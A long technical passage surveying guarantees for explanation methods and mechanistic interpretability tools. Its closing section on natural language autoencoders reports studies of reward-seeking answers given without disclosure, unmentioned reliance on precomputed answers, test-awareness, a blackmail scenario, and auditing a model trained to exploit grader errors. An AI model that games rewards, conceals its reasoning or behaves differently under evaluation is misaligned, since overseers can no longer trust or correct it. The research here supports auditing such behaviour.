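LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same prediction give different weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that when the explained model is linear, the weights approach fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, and they derived a formula for those values. They studied a simplified version of LIME for numerical tables, which divides each feature into ranges. Their analysis assumes that the features follow normal distributions with equal variance, that each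 perturbation's influence on the fit depends on its straight-line distance from the explained input, and that there is no penalty on complexity.

Each feature's weight is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, so a feature that the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, which ignores eight other features. With a neighbourhood of width 1, LIME gave $x_1$ a weight of about 11.4 and $x_2$ a weight of about −4.1, although the model depends on both equally. With a width of 0.53, the weight of $x_2$ was zero.

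This happens because a weight compares the model's average output inside the person's range with its average output outside. Suppose a feature has mean $\mu = 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 1$, and the person's value is $\xi = 0.43$, in the range from 0 to 0.67. After weighting for closeness with width $\nu$, the samples follow a normal curve with its centre at

$$\frac{\nu^2\mu + \sigma^2\xi}{\nu^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

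At $\nu = 0.53$ the centre is 0.34, the middle of the range. Samples inside and outside the range then have the same average value, so a linear model gives both groups the same average output, and the feature gets no weight, however large its coefficient in that model.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extends the convergence proof to any model with bounded outputs and to LIME's default settings, apart from a small penalty that hardly matters in practice. Under these settings, the width no longer affects the weights for a linear model, but the number of ranges does. A feature's weight is its coefficient in the model times the difference between the average value in the person's range and the mean of the averages in the other ranges. If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and LIME divides it into five ranges, their averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Anyone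 in the middle range gets a weight of zero, because that range's average and the mean of the other four are both 0. With four ranges, a person at 1 gets 3.3 times the coefficient and a person at −1 gets −3.3 times the coefficient, even though their values are close and the model is linear. In an experiment with ten such features, changing from four ranges to five brought all ten weights close to zero.

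To guarantee weights accurate to 0.1 with 95% probability, the proof's bound requires about $10^{20}$ perturbations for ten features, four ranges, and outputs between −1 and 1. As with image LIME, far fewer are enough in practice, and results with the default of 5,000 matched the theory well on linear models. A user who runs LIME with many perturbations can expect similar weights from another run, and weights near zero for features the model doesn't use. However, a zero weight does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

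### SHAP's values obey axioms

Lundberg and Lee based their guarantee on three properties. *Local accuracy*, also called completeness, means that the attributions have the right total. *Missingness* means that a component absent from the original input gets zero. *Consistency* means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whichever other features are present. Lundberg and Lee state that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

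The 1985 game-theory result behind this also requires equal shares for interchangeable features. That condition is necessary, although Lundberg and Lee call it redundant. Without it, an explainer could always add the features in the same order, credit each one with the change it makes, and still satisfy all three properties. In the first "not bad" example, where the score rises from 0.5 for an empty text to 0.9, adding "not" first gives 0 to "not" and 0.4 to "bad". Adding "bad" first gives 0.8 to "not" and −0.4 to "bad". The Shapley values are 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad". All three pairs of values add up to 0.4, and only the equal-shares condition rules out the two that depend on an arbitrary order.

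The theorem also applies only after the analyst has chosen what replaces an absent feature. For the defendant with a court-appointed lawyer, the marginal and conditional values both satisfy the axioms, but only the marginal values assign zero to the lawyer feature. Many different sets of values can add up to the correct total, so the total doesn't determine the individual values.

Computing exact Shapley values generally requires the model's output for every subset of the features, which means more than a billion subsets for 30 features. Practical programs sample subsets or assume that features are independent, so their results satisfy the axioms only approximately. A user can conclude only that exact values divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction by a fixed rule, given the stated choice of replacement values.

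### Sufficient reasons

A *formal sufficient reason*, or abductive explanation, is a set of features that guarantees the predicted class. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, credit the definition to Ignatiev and colleagues (2019). Let $\Omega(x)$ be the set of altered inputs under consideration. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if, for every $x'$ in $\Omega(x)$,

$$x'_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{class}(x') = \operatorname{class}(x).$$

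An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% would meet this condition. However, anchors are found by sampling, while a sufficient reason comes with a proof that covers every input in $\Omega(x)$.

Take a model that grants a loan if the applicant has a guarantor, or has both a job and savings:

$$f = \text{guarantor} \lor (\text{job} \land \text{savings}).$$

An applicant has a guarantor, a job and savings. The set {guarantor} is sufficient, because the model grants the loan whatever the other two values are. The set {job, savings} is also sufficient, but neither {job} nor {savings} is sufficient alone. Both sufficient sets are *minimal*, because removing any member destroys the guarantee, but only {guarantor} is *minimum*, the smallest possible.

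The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one by one, keeping fixed any feature whose release could change the class. If it tries the guarantor first, it can free that feature, since the job and savings still secure the loan. It must then keep both, so it returns {job, savings}. If it tries the job and savings first, it returns {guarantor}. The order therefore determines which of two correct explanations the applicant receives. The algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass, because each of the three passes alone, but freeing them all would allow a refusal.

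For a neural network, each of these tests is a separate proof about all the inputs in a region. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that such problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them in reasonable time as networks grow. The researchers save time by working on a smaller, simplified network. A set that suffices for the simplified network also suffices for the original, though it may not be minimal for the original.

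De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tried the standard approach on a seven-layer image network with 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per test, explaining one image took about four hours for a handwritten digit and seven hours for a small colour photograph. The explanations of the digits contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The program kept these pixels because their tests ran out of time, not because it had shown that they mattered, so the set was certainly sufficient but probably far from minimal. De Palma and colleagues therefore report such pixels separately as "unknown" and let them vary in later tests. This cut the time for a digit to 74 minutes and identified 207 pixels that provably let the class change when they are allowed to vary. These figures are averages over only three images.

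FAME is faster because it doesn't require exact answers. It computes a linear upper bound on how far any other class's score could rise above the predicted one, then adds up the most that each pixel in a batch could contribute to that bound. If the total still leaves the predicted class ahead, FAME frees the whole batch. For a convolutional network that reads traffic signs, this gave explanations of 322 features in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading exact method. Boumazouza and colleagues also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, on small colour photographs. These networks are all much smaller than current language models.

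The image results also depend on a narrow $\Omega(x)$. In the FAME experiments, each pixel outside the explanation could change by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee therefore covers only changes too faint to notice, and blacking out one of these pixels might still change the model's answer.

Some methods describe the guaranteed region by relations between features instead of a list of fixed values. An example in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) has the form "$x_1 \geq 3$ and $x_1 - x_2 \geq 1$, with $x_3 = 1$". Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues extended this approach to deeper networks in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They acknowledge that the resulting formulas are large and complex, and that people need separate tools to interpret them.

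### Explanations that are right with a stated probability

A proof that covers every input may be out of reach, or stricter than anyone needs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two probabilities instead. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation for input $x$, and draw other inputs $x'$ from the population $\mu$ in which people will use the explainer. Then

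$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\bigr],$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl[f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ is true of } x'\bigr].$$

Suppose an explainer explains the label "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Consistency measures how often other pictures with that explanation get the label "savannah". Sufficiency measures how often all pictures with a zebra get that label, including those for which the explainer cited a baobab tree instead.

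Unlike LIME, SHAP has perfect consistency, since two inputs with the same list of attributions must have the same total and therefore the same output. This is a weak guarantee, because repeating the entire input as its own explanation is perfectly consistent too. Sufficiency doesn't identify the features a model uses either. For a high-risk defendant, the explanation "has a court-appointed lawyer" has a sufficiency of 95% in the earlier population, even though the model ignores lawyers.

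To estimate either probability, an auditor needs several people to whom the same explanation applies. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ if the sample size is at least

$$n \geq N\cdot\frac{12}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{3}{\varepsilon},$$

where $N$ is the number of different explanations that the explainer can give. With 64 explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (so $\varepsilon = 0.01$), the bound is about 440,000 people. Their experiments needed far fewer, but the dependence on $N$ was real. They used decision trees to explain themselves, so the true score was 1. For a tree with 64 end points, a small sample gave an accurate estimate, while one with 2,048 needed 4,300 records before the estimate reached even 0.9.

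The scores cannot be estimated if no explanation ever repeats. Dasgupta and colleagues construct two explainers that give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has scores of 1 and the other has scores of 0.5. SHAP explanations rarely repeat because their values are long decimals. On the Adult census data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, while its true consistency was 1. Rounding the values heavily raised the estimate to 0.95. The scores also depend on the population. When the researchers split the same data into two groups with different shares of high earners, anchors had the best consistency in one group and SHAP in the other.

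Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, certify a different probability, called *soft stability*. It is the probability that a prediction made from only the features an attribution ranks highest stays the same when a few others are restored at random. The certificate works for any model and any attribution method, because it only requires querying the model. By a standard bound on estimated proportions, 150 random trials are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. A high value means that the top-ranked features are usually enough to determine the prediction on these masked inputs, which can be as unfamiliar to the model as LIME's blacked-out photographs. The guarantee in *Explanation Cards* concerns the stability of the SHAP values themselves.

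### Whether a simple approximation exists

All these guarantees assume that someone has already computed an explanation. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether any small decision tree could approximate a yes-or-no classifier. Their tree explains the whole model rather than one prediction, and it uses only simple questions from a fixed set.

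Suppose the classifier labels points "yes" if they lie inside a circle. If the tree can split only on horizontal position, it can't distinguish two points on the same vertical line, so no tree of any size works for every dataset. If it can split along any straight line, a polygon with enough sides can match the circle as closely as needed. But the polygon needs more sides when more of the data lie near the circle's edge, so no fixed tree depth is enough for every dataset. If a given ring around the circle contains no data, the outline of a single polygon fits within the ring, and one fixed depth is enough for any such dataset and any accuracy.

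Bressan and colleagues prove that only three cases are possible when the family of questions is simple enough (technically, when it has finite VC dimension). Either no tree can approximate the classifier to every accuracy on all data, or trees can but with no general limit on their depth, or one constant depth always suffices. Intermediate cases, such as a depth that has to grow slowly as the required accuracy rises, cannot occur.

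The constant can be large, however. Suppose trees of depth $d$ always beat random guessing by at least $\gamma$, whatever the data. For any family of questions, the proof then gives a tree with error $\varepsilon$ and a depth of at most

$$\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For $d = 3$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and an error of 1%, that is several hundred levels, too many for anyone to read. The theory also doesn't cover how to find the tree or how much data or computing this would take. A favourable answer means that a developer's search for a readable approximation is not hopeless in principle.

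| Guarantee | Main assumption | Price | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's weights converge | Bounded outputs and no complexity penalty | Many perturbations | Another run will give similar weights |
| SHAP's axioms | A fixed choice of replacement values | Up to $2^M$ queries for $M$ features | The values divide the prediction's distance from the average by a fixed rule |
| Sufficient reason | Access to the network and a stated set of altered inputs | Many NP-complete tests | The class cannot change within that set while the listed features stay fixed |
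| Consistency and sufficiency | A random sample from the right population, with repeated explanations | More people for every additional explanation | How often the same explanation goes with the same prediction |
| Soft stability | Random restoration of hidden features | About 150 queries for an error of 0.1 | How often the prediction survives when more features return |
| Interpretable approximation | Small trees beat guessing on all data | No method for finding the tree | A tree of limited depth exists |

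### Guarantees about parts of a network

Every guarantee in the table concerns either the explainer's procedure or the relation between the model's inputs and outputs, so the two XOR networks would receive the same sufficient reasons, scores and decision tree. Methods that examine the network's internals come closest to being an exception.

Kolárik and colleagues use internal neurons to speed up their proofs. Their program records which neurons are active at the explained input, then fixes some neurons in that state and steers the search towards that state for others. The resulting proof still shows only that the network assigns one class to every input in a region.

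Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and certify *circuits*, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. They freeze the activations of everything outside the circuit $C$ at fixed values $\alpha$, and prove that the output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full network's output for every input $z$ in a continuous region $Z$:

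$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \text{rest} = \alpha) - f(z)\rVert \leq \delta \quad\text{for all } z \in Z.$$

A certificate can also cover all the values that the frozen activations take across inputs in the region. Either kind of certificate describes the network's internals, since it shows that some components are enough to reproduce the behaviour. In reported results on image networks, arbitrarily small changes to the input could break circuits that other researchers' methods had found by sampling.

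However, a circuit still passes the test if its outputs agree with the network's. In a toy example from the same paper, a network combines six components by XOR ($\oplus$), and its output always equals its second input, $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ directly. Two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and combining them also gives $x_2$ because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. These circuits, the single component and the pair, have no component in common, and both reproduce the output perfectly. Hadad and colleagues can prove which is smaller, but size doesn't determine which one the network relies on, and the full network runs both.

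*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that the circuit found for a concept stays stable when the example data change, but warns that a certified circuit is not a complete account of the model. Even if a circuit is stable and sufficient, its activations can encode something other than the concept in its label. None of these certificates, for circuits or for explanations of outputs, shows that an explanation correctly describes an internal representation.

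## Does looking inside the model close the gap?

A researcher who can read a network's activations can tell apart networks that agree on every output. For example, the hidden values of the two XOR networks differ on two of the four inputs. A researcher who suspects that a pattern of activations stands for a concept can also test this by changing the pattern, letting the network finish its computation, and seeing whether the output changes as expected.

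Such an experiment could settle whether a network has a general representation of negation or has memorised the phrase "not bad". Suppose a researcher finds a pattern that seems to stand for negation. If it does, removing it should turn the verdict on "not bad" negative and the verdict on "not good" positive. If the pattern only stands for the phrase "not bad", removing it should leave the verdict on "not good" negative.

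The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *mechanistic interpretability* for the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Many mechanistic interpretability tools fit a second model to the network's activations, and that model can differ from the network just as LIME's formula can differ from the black box it approximates.

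### Concept directions

A *concept direction* is a list of numbers $v$, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation in $a$ by its number and adding the results gives a score, $v\cdot a$. Researchers choose $v$ so that the score is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. They can find $v$ by training a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. They can also subtract the activations for a text without the concept from those for an otherwise matching text with it.

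Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations, which is called *steering*, raises the score. The formula

$$a' = a - \frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

sets the score to zero and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

An accurate probe shows only that information about the concept is present. As Sawant and Krejčí point out, it does not show whether or how the model uses that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties they do not need for their task. A probe's accuracy on a property also need not match how much that property affects the model's behaviour.

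Removing the concept and watching the output gives better evidence, because an unchanged output would refute the hypothesis. If the output changes, the pattern is causally relevant, but its exact role is still open. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with zebra finches. Briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but if the region is destroyed, the bird eventually recovers its song. The brief silencing also disrupts regions downstream, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes.

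Removing a component can also understate its role. When researchers remove an attention head, which moves information between words, later components can partly make up for the loss. Similarly, deleting "great" from a review may not change a model's prediction if the review also contains "superb". Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs and predicting which later quantities should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. Few roles would explain a whole pattern of changes, whereas several can explain a single change in the output.

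### Bottlenecks made of concepts

A *post hoc concept bottleneck* turns concept directions into a classifier. The trained network $f$ stays frozen and converts an image into activations. A new layer $\pi$ converts the activations into $K$ concept scores, such as "yellow belly" and "black crown", and a new classifier $h$ names the bird from those scores alone:

$$x \;\to\; f(x) \;\to\; \pi(f(x)) \;\to\; h(\pi(f(x))).$$

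The bottleneck is a second model, because the original network went from activations to an answer without concept scores. If a hospital uses the bottleneck in place of the original network, the scores do determine its decisions. But the score called "yellow belly" may still measure something else.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied this risk in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They call $\pi$ faithful if it predicts the true concept labels as well as possible on images from the task. This meaning of "faithful" is narrower than the one used so far because it leaves out whether the original network relied on the concept.

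High accuracy on the task is no evidence of faithfulness in this sense. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, bottlenecks with random numbers in place of concept directions came close to those built from real concepts when both had the same number of scores. The reason is that $h$ can undo the random mixing. Suppose the activations vary in only two ways, $s$ and $t$, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores

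$$c_1 = 3s + t, \qquad c_2 = s - 2t.$$

Then $s = (2c_1 + c_2)/7$ and $t = (c_1 - 3c_2)/7$, so the classifier can recover the activations exactly and ignore the scores' names. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for activations that lie in a flat subspace, provided there are at least as many scores as dimensions in the subspace.

Few datasets come with concept labels, so developers often have another model supply them. CLIP, for example, which matches images with text, can judge whether a picture contains a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when such *surrogate labels* lead to a faithful bottleneck. Let $c^*(x)$ be the true labels and $\tilde c(x)$ the surrogate ones. For common choices of $\pi$ and its training loss, the slope of the true error at the point where training on the surrogate labels ends is proportional to

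$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes f(x)\bigr],$$

the average product of each label error with each activation. At a faithful solution this has to be zero. It is zero if the labels are accurate, and also if the errors are orthogonal to the activations, which means that the products cancel out on average. A labeller that sees a boat wherever there is water makes errors that follow the network's response to water, so the "boat" score learns to respond to water too.

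They tested this on drawings of coloured, textured shapes for which every concept label is known. For the last column of the table, they replaced the trained classifier $h$ with the correct rule for mapping concepts to the 36 classes, so the values there are high only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Classes right, trained classifier | Classes right, correct rule |
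|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

None of the failures can be seen in the trained classifier. Random labeling errors do not meet the condition exactly, because a flip always lowers a label of 1 and raises a label of 0, but they do little harm. With 25% of labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent, so a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two.

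The table also casts doubt on Schmalwasser and colleagues' suggestion to rank labellers by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranks best because it has the weakest correlation, at 0.142 compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, yet its bottleneck does barely better than guessing under the correct rule. The correlations are too close together to be strong evidence for a ranking, and they don't measure how large the errors are.

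In the second row, the labels were correct but the images came from elsewhere, so "striped" looked different in training and in use. Developers can detect this without any concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of images using their activations. The more easily it can do so, the less developers should trust the concepts. In the experiments, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the actual errors.

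### Sparse autoencoders

A bottleneck contains only the concepts that somebody thought of. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that supplied the internal features in the earlier test of SHAP on edited texts, finds its own. It is a small network that rewrites the activations $a$ as a much longer list of *features* $z$, most of them zero for any one input, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. In a common version,

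$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. Researchers then name each feature, for example "negation", by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. These features are directions in the network's activations, whereas LIME and SHAP assign weights to features of the input.

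An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and even a small error can have a large effect on later layers. Suppose the activations have two independent parts, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1. An autoencoder that drops the smaller part still explains 99% of the variance. But if the next layer adds the larger part to 100 times the smaller part, the part that the autoencoder dropped accounts for 99% of the variance in the result.

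Two autoencoders can also split the same activations into different features, as Hu and colleagues conclude from earlier work. Individual features may differ between training runs while the wider subspaces they occupy stay the same. Finding a feature for "negation" in one run is therefore weak evidence that the network represents negation as a single unit.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the second model is often unnecessary. Researchers turned to autoencoders because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most of this mixing to design flaws in early networks and to weak tools. In the last layer of an improved design, Cammarata reports, 99 to 100% of neurons are easy to interpret. For one open language model, Cammarata estimates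 that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

If this holds up, researchers could study the network's own neurons, with no reconstruction error. They would still have to name each neuron and show that the network uses it as the name suggests. Hu and colleagues note that how selectively a unit responds has poorly predicted how much the network's performance depends on it.

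### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds, but not how the next layer uses it. A *transcoder* takes a layer's input and predicts its output, also through a long list of mostly inactive features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability. Researchers can replace each such layer with a transcoder to get a *replacement model*, whose steps they can follow from feature to feature.

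Anthropic used this approach for *circuit tracing*, which draws a graph of how features affect one another and the output for a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they found that features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were active before it began the second line. The graph describes the replacement model, so the finding applies to Claude only if both work the same way.

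They need not, as Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows with a network simple enough to check. The network computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then repeated one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to $p$ as a whole and produces the full answer for it. The original network processes $p$ like any other input, so the memorisation exists only in the transcoder.

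The extra feature appears because training penalizes active features. Handling each nonzero input of $p$ separately takes three features, but memorizing the answer takes only one. Suppose the extra feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, that it writes its value into the first three outputs, and that no other feature is active near $p$. At $p$ its value is 1, so the transcoder gives the right answer. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the transcoder gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$ for those outputs, but the network gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$. A graph based on the transcoder would wrongly show the second output depending on the first input.

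The example suggests a remedy, since the two models agree at $p$ but have different slopes there. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the slopes,

$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert^2,$$

where $J$ is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and warns that a perfect match of slopes may not even be desirable in real networks.

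Olah also gives a reason for some confidence. Two sorting programs can return the same sorted list by different methods, but if their memory must match after every step, they probably have to use the same method. Transcoders trained one layer at a time are similarly constrained, because each must match the network's actual values after its layer.

*Cross-layer* transcoders relax this requirement by letting a feature in an early layer write directly into later ones, which makes the graphs smaller. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the cost on a network that computes

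$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

in two steps. The first layer works out the two XORs and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating a single feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Anyone reading the resulting graph would conclude that the network solves the problem in one step, but if the second layer could not read the two XORs, the network could not produce the answer.

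Training rewards this shortcut because it penalizes each active feature, while an extra connection from a feature that is already active adds little to the penalty. Evidence that the same thing happens in full-sized language models is still preliminary, because nobody knows those models' true circuits.

### Untrained networks as a control

The scrambling tests for saliency maps can be adapted to internal methods by running the tool on a network with random weights. Any concept the tool finds there must come from the data or the tool itself.

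A linear probe can fail this test completely. Suppose a layer computes $a = Wx$, where $W$ is a random invertible matrix, and a weighted sum $u \cdot x$ already detects the concept in the raw input. Choose $v = (W^{-1})^{\top}u$. Then

$$v\cdot a = u^{\top}W^{-1}Wx = u\cdot x,$$

so the probe is exactly as accurate on the untrained layer as on the input. Sparse autoencoders run a similar risk. Texts and photographs have plenty of structure that people can name, and a random layer passes some of it on, so an autoencoder could find readable features in a network that has never been trained. A readable feature is evidence of learning only to the extent that tools find fewer or worse ones in an untrained copy.

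The bottlenecks with random scores are a milder version of this control, since they randomise the concept layer but keep the trained network. Their task accuracy did not distinguish real concepts from meaningless ones. For steering, the natural control is a random direction of the same length, because any large enough push on the activations will change the output somehow.

### Turning activations into text

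A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the language model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a list of activations $a$ and writes a description $d$. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards both for a small error

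$$\lVert a - \mathrm{reconstructor}(d)\rVert^2.$$

Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by another Claude model. They had asked that model to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training, 60 to 80%.

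The training objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. It does not penalize a false sentence that helps the reconstructor, and the style of the descriptions began as one model's guess about another. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could infer things that the activations do not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the descriptions with other evidence.

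Readers can check a description's statements about the passage the model was reading against the passage itself. Many of these statements were false, and the share of false ones hardly changed during training. For a text on Korean historical records, a description might name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several nearby words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Readers can't use the passage to check statements about the model's plans or suspicions, which people most want to know about.

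The two copies could have developed a private code in which innocent-looking words carry other information. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so reconstruction seems to depend mostly on their ordinary meaning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrot" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They then ran the reconstructor on both versions and used the difference between the results as a direction to add to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But this worked only about half the time, and some of the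 lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". A stricter test, replacing the activation with the reconstructed one, had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku with an autoencoder for a different layer.

The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this objection. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the edited version made odd answers more common, and worked better than steering in a random direction. The edit named no number, so it seems to have changed something that leads to the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not recur on the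 public version of the model.

Other tools can provide evidence that the descriptions are right. In another case, a user asked for a sum whose answer is 491, and a rigged calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the calculator's result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A circuit graph provided useful support, since it showed features for "ends in 91" already active while the model read the question. But the graph is built on sparse autoencoder features, so the evidence for one fitted model comes from another fitted model.

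Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the answer began, the descriptions referred to Russian as though it were the user's first language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is the most convincing check, because the training data exist independently of the autoencoder and could easily have contained no such examples.

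There is no independent record of whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower that suspicion. They sampled 50 positions in each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. At least one did in 2 of 50 cases from ordinary coding sessions, and in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 test suites. On 7 of those 10 suites, the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction on all six suites tried.

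These results can be used to compare conditions, but a rate of 20% does not mean that the model is 20% sure. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model's own output did, apparently because the 50 sampled positions missed the few sentences that mentioned one.

The descriptions also helped automated auditors find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. Its developers had trained it to exploit known errors in the system that grades its answers. Auditors with natural language autoencoders could identify this cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so some of the answer may have come from its own memory rather than from the activations.

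Simpler tools for translating activations into words have less capacity to add content that the activations don't contain. The *Jacobian lens* uses one linear map per layer to turn activations into a list of words. Each map is an average of slopes over many positions in text, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, mostly discards the clusters that give poor results, and filters out spurious words afterwards. They report that this version finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. However, the filtered list partly reflects someone's decision about which words count as spurious.

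### Is this the surrogate problem again?

There is a good case that tools for looking inside a model have the same problem as local explanations. Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and verbalizers are all extra models trained to imitate something, and their reconstruction scores measure fidelity to activations just as LIME's score measures fidelity to outputs. The cross-layer transcoder had perfect fidelity but the wrong mechanism, like a surrogate that matches a risk score by using the wrong feature. LIME can test a model on people who could not exist, and steering may similarly produce activations that the network would never reach on its own. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems, and false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among its risks.

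The argument that looking inside the model is a real advance rests on interventions. Researchers use the fitted model to form a hypothesis, then test it by intervening in the original network, where it can fail. One hypothesis did fail, at least in part, when half of the attempts to turn the rabbit into a mouse did not work. LIME also queries the original model, but it tests only the model's outputs. Internal tools also have to match far more than LIME does, since a transcoder for one layer must reproduce a long list of values for every word.

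On balance, internal methods narrow the gap when researchers intervene on the model's internals, and do much less when researchers stop at a readable feature or a good reconstruction. Even interventions mostly show only that a pattern matters, not what it represents or how the network combines it with others.

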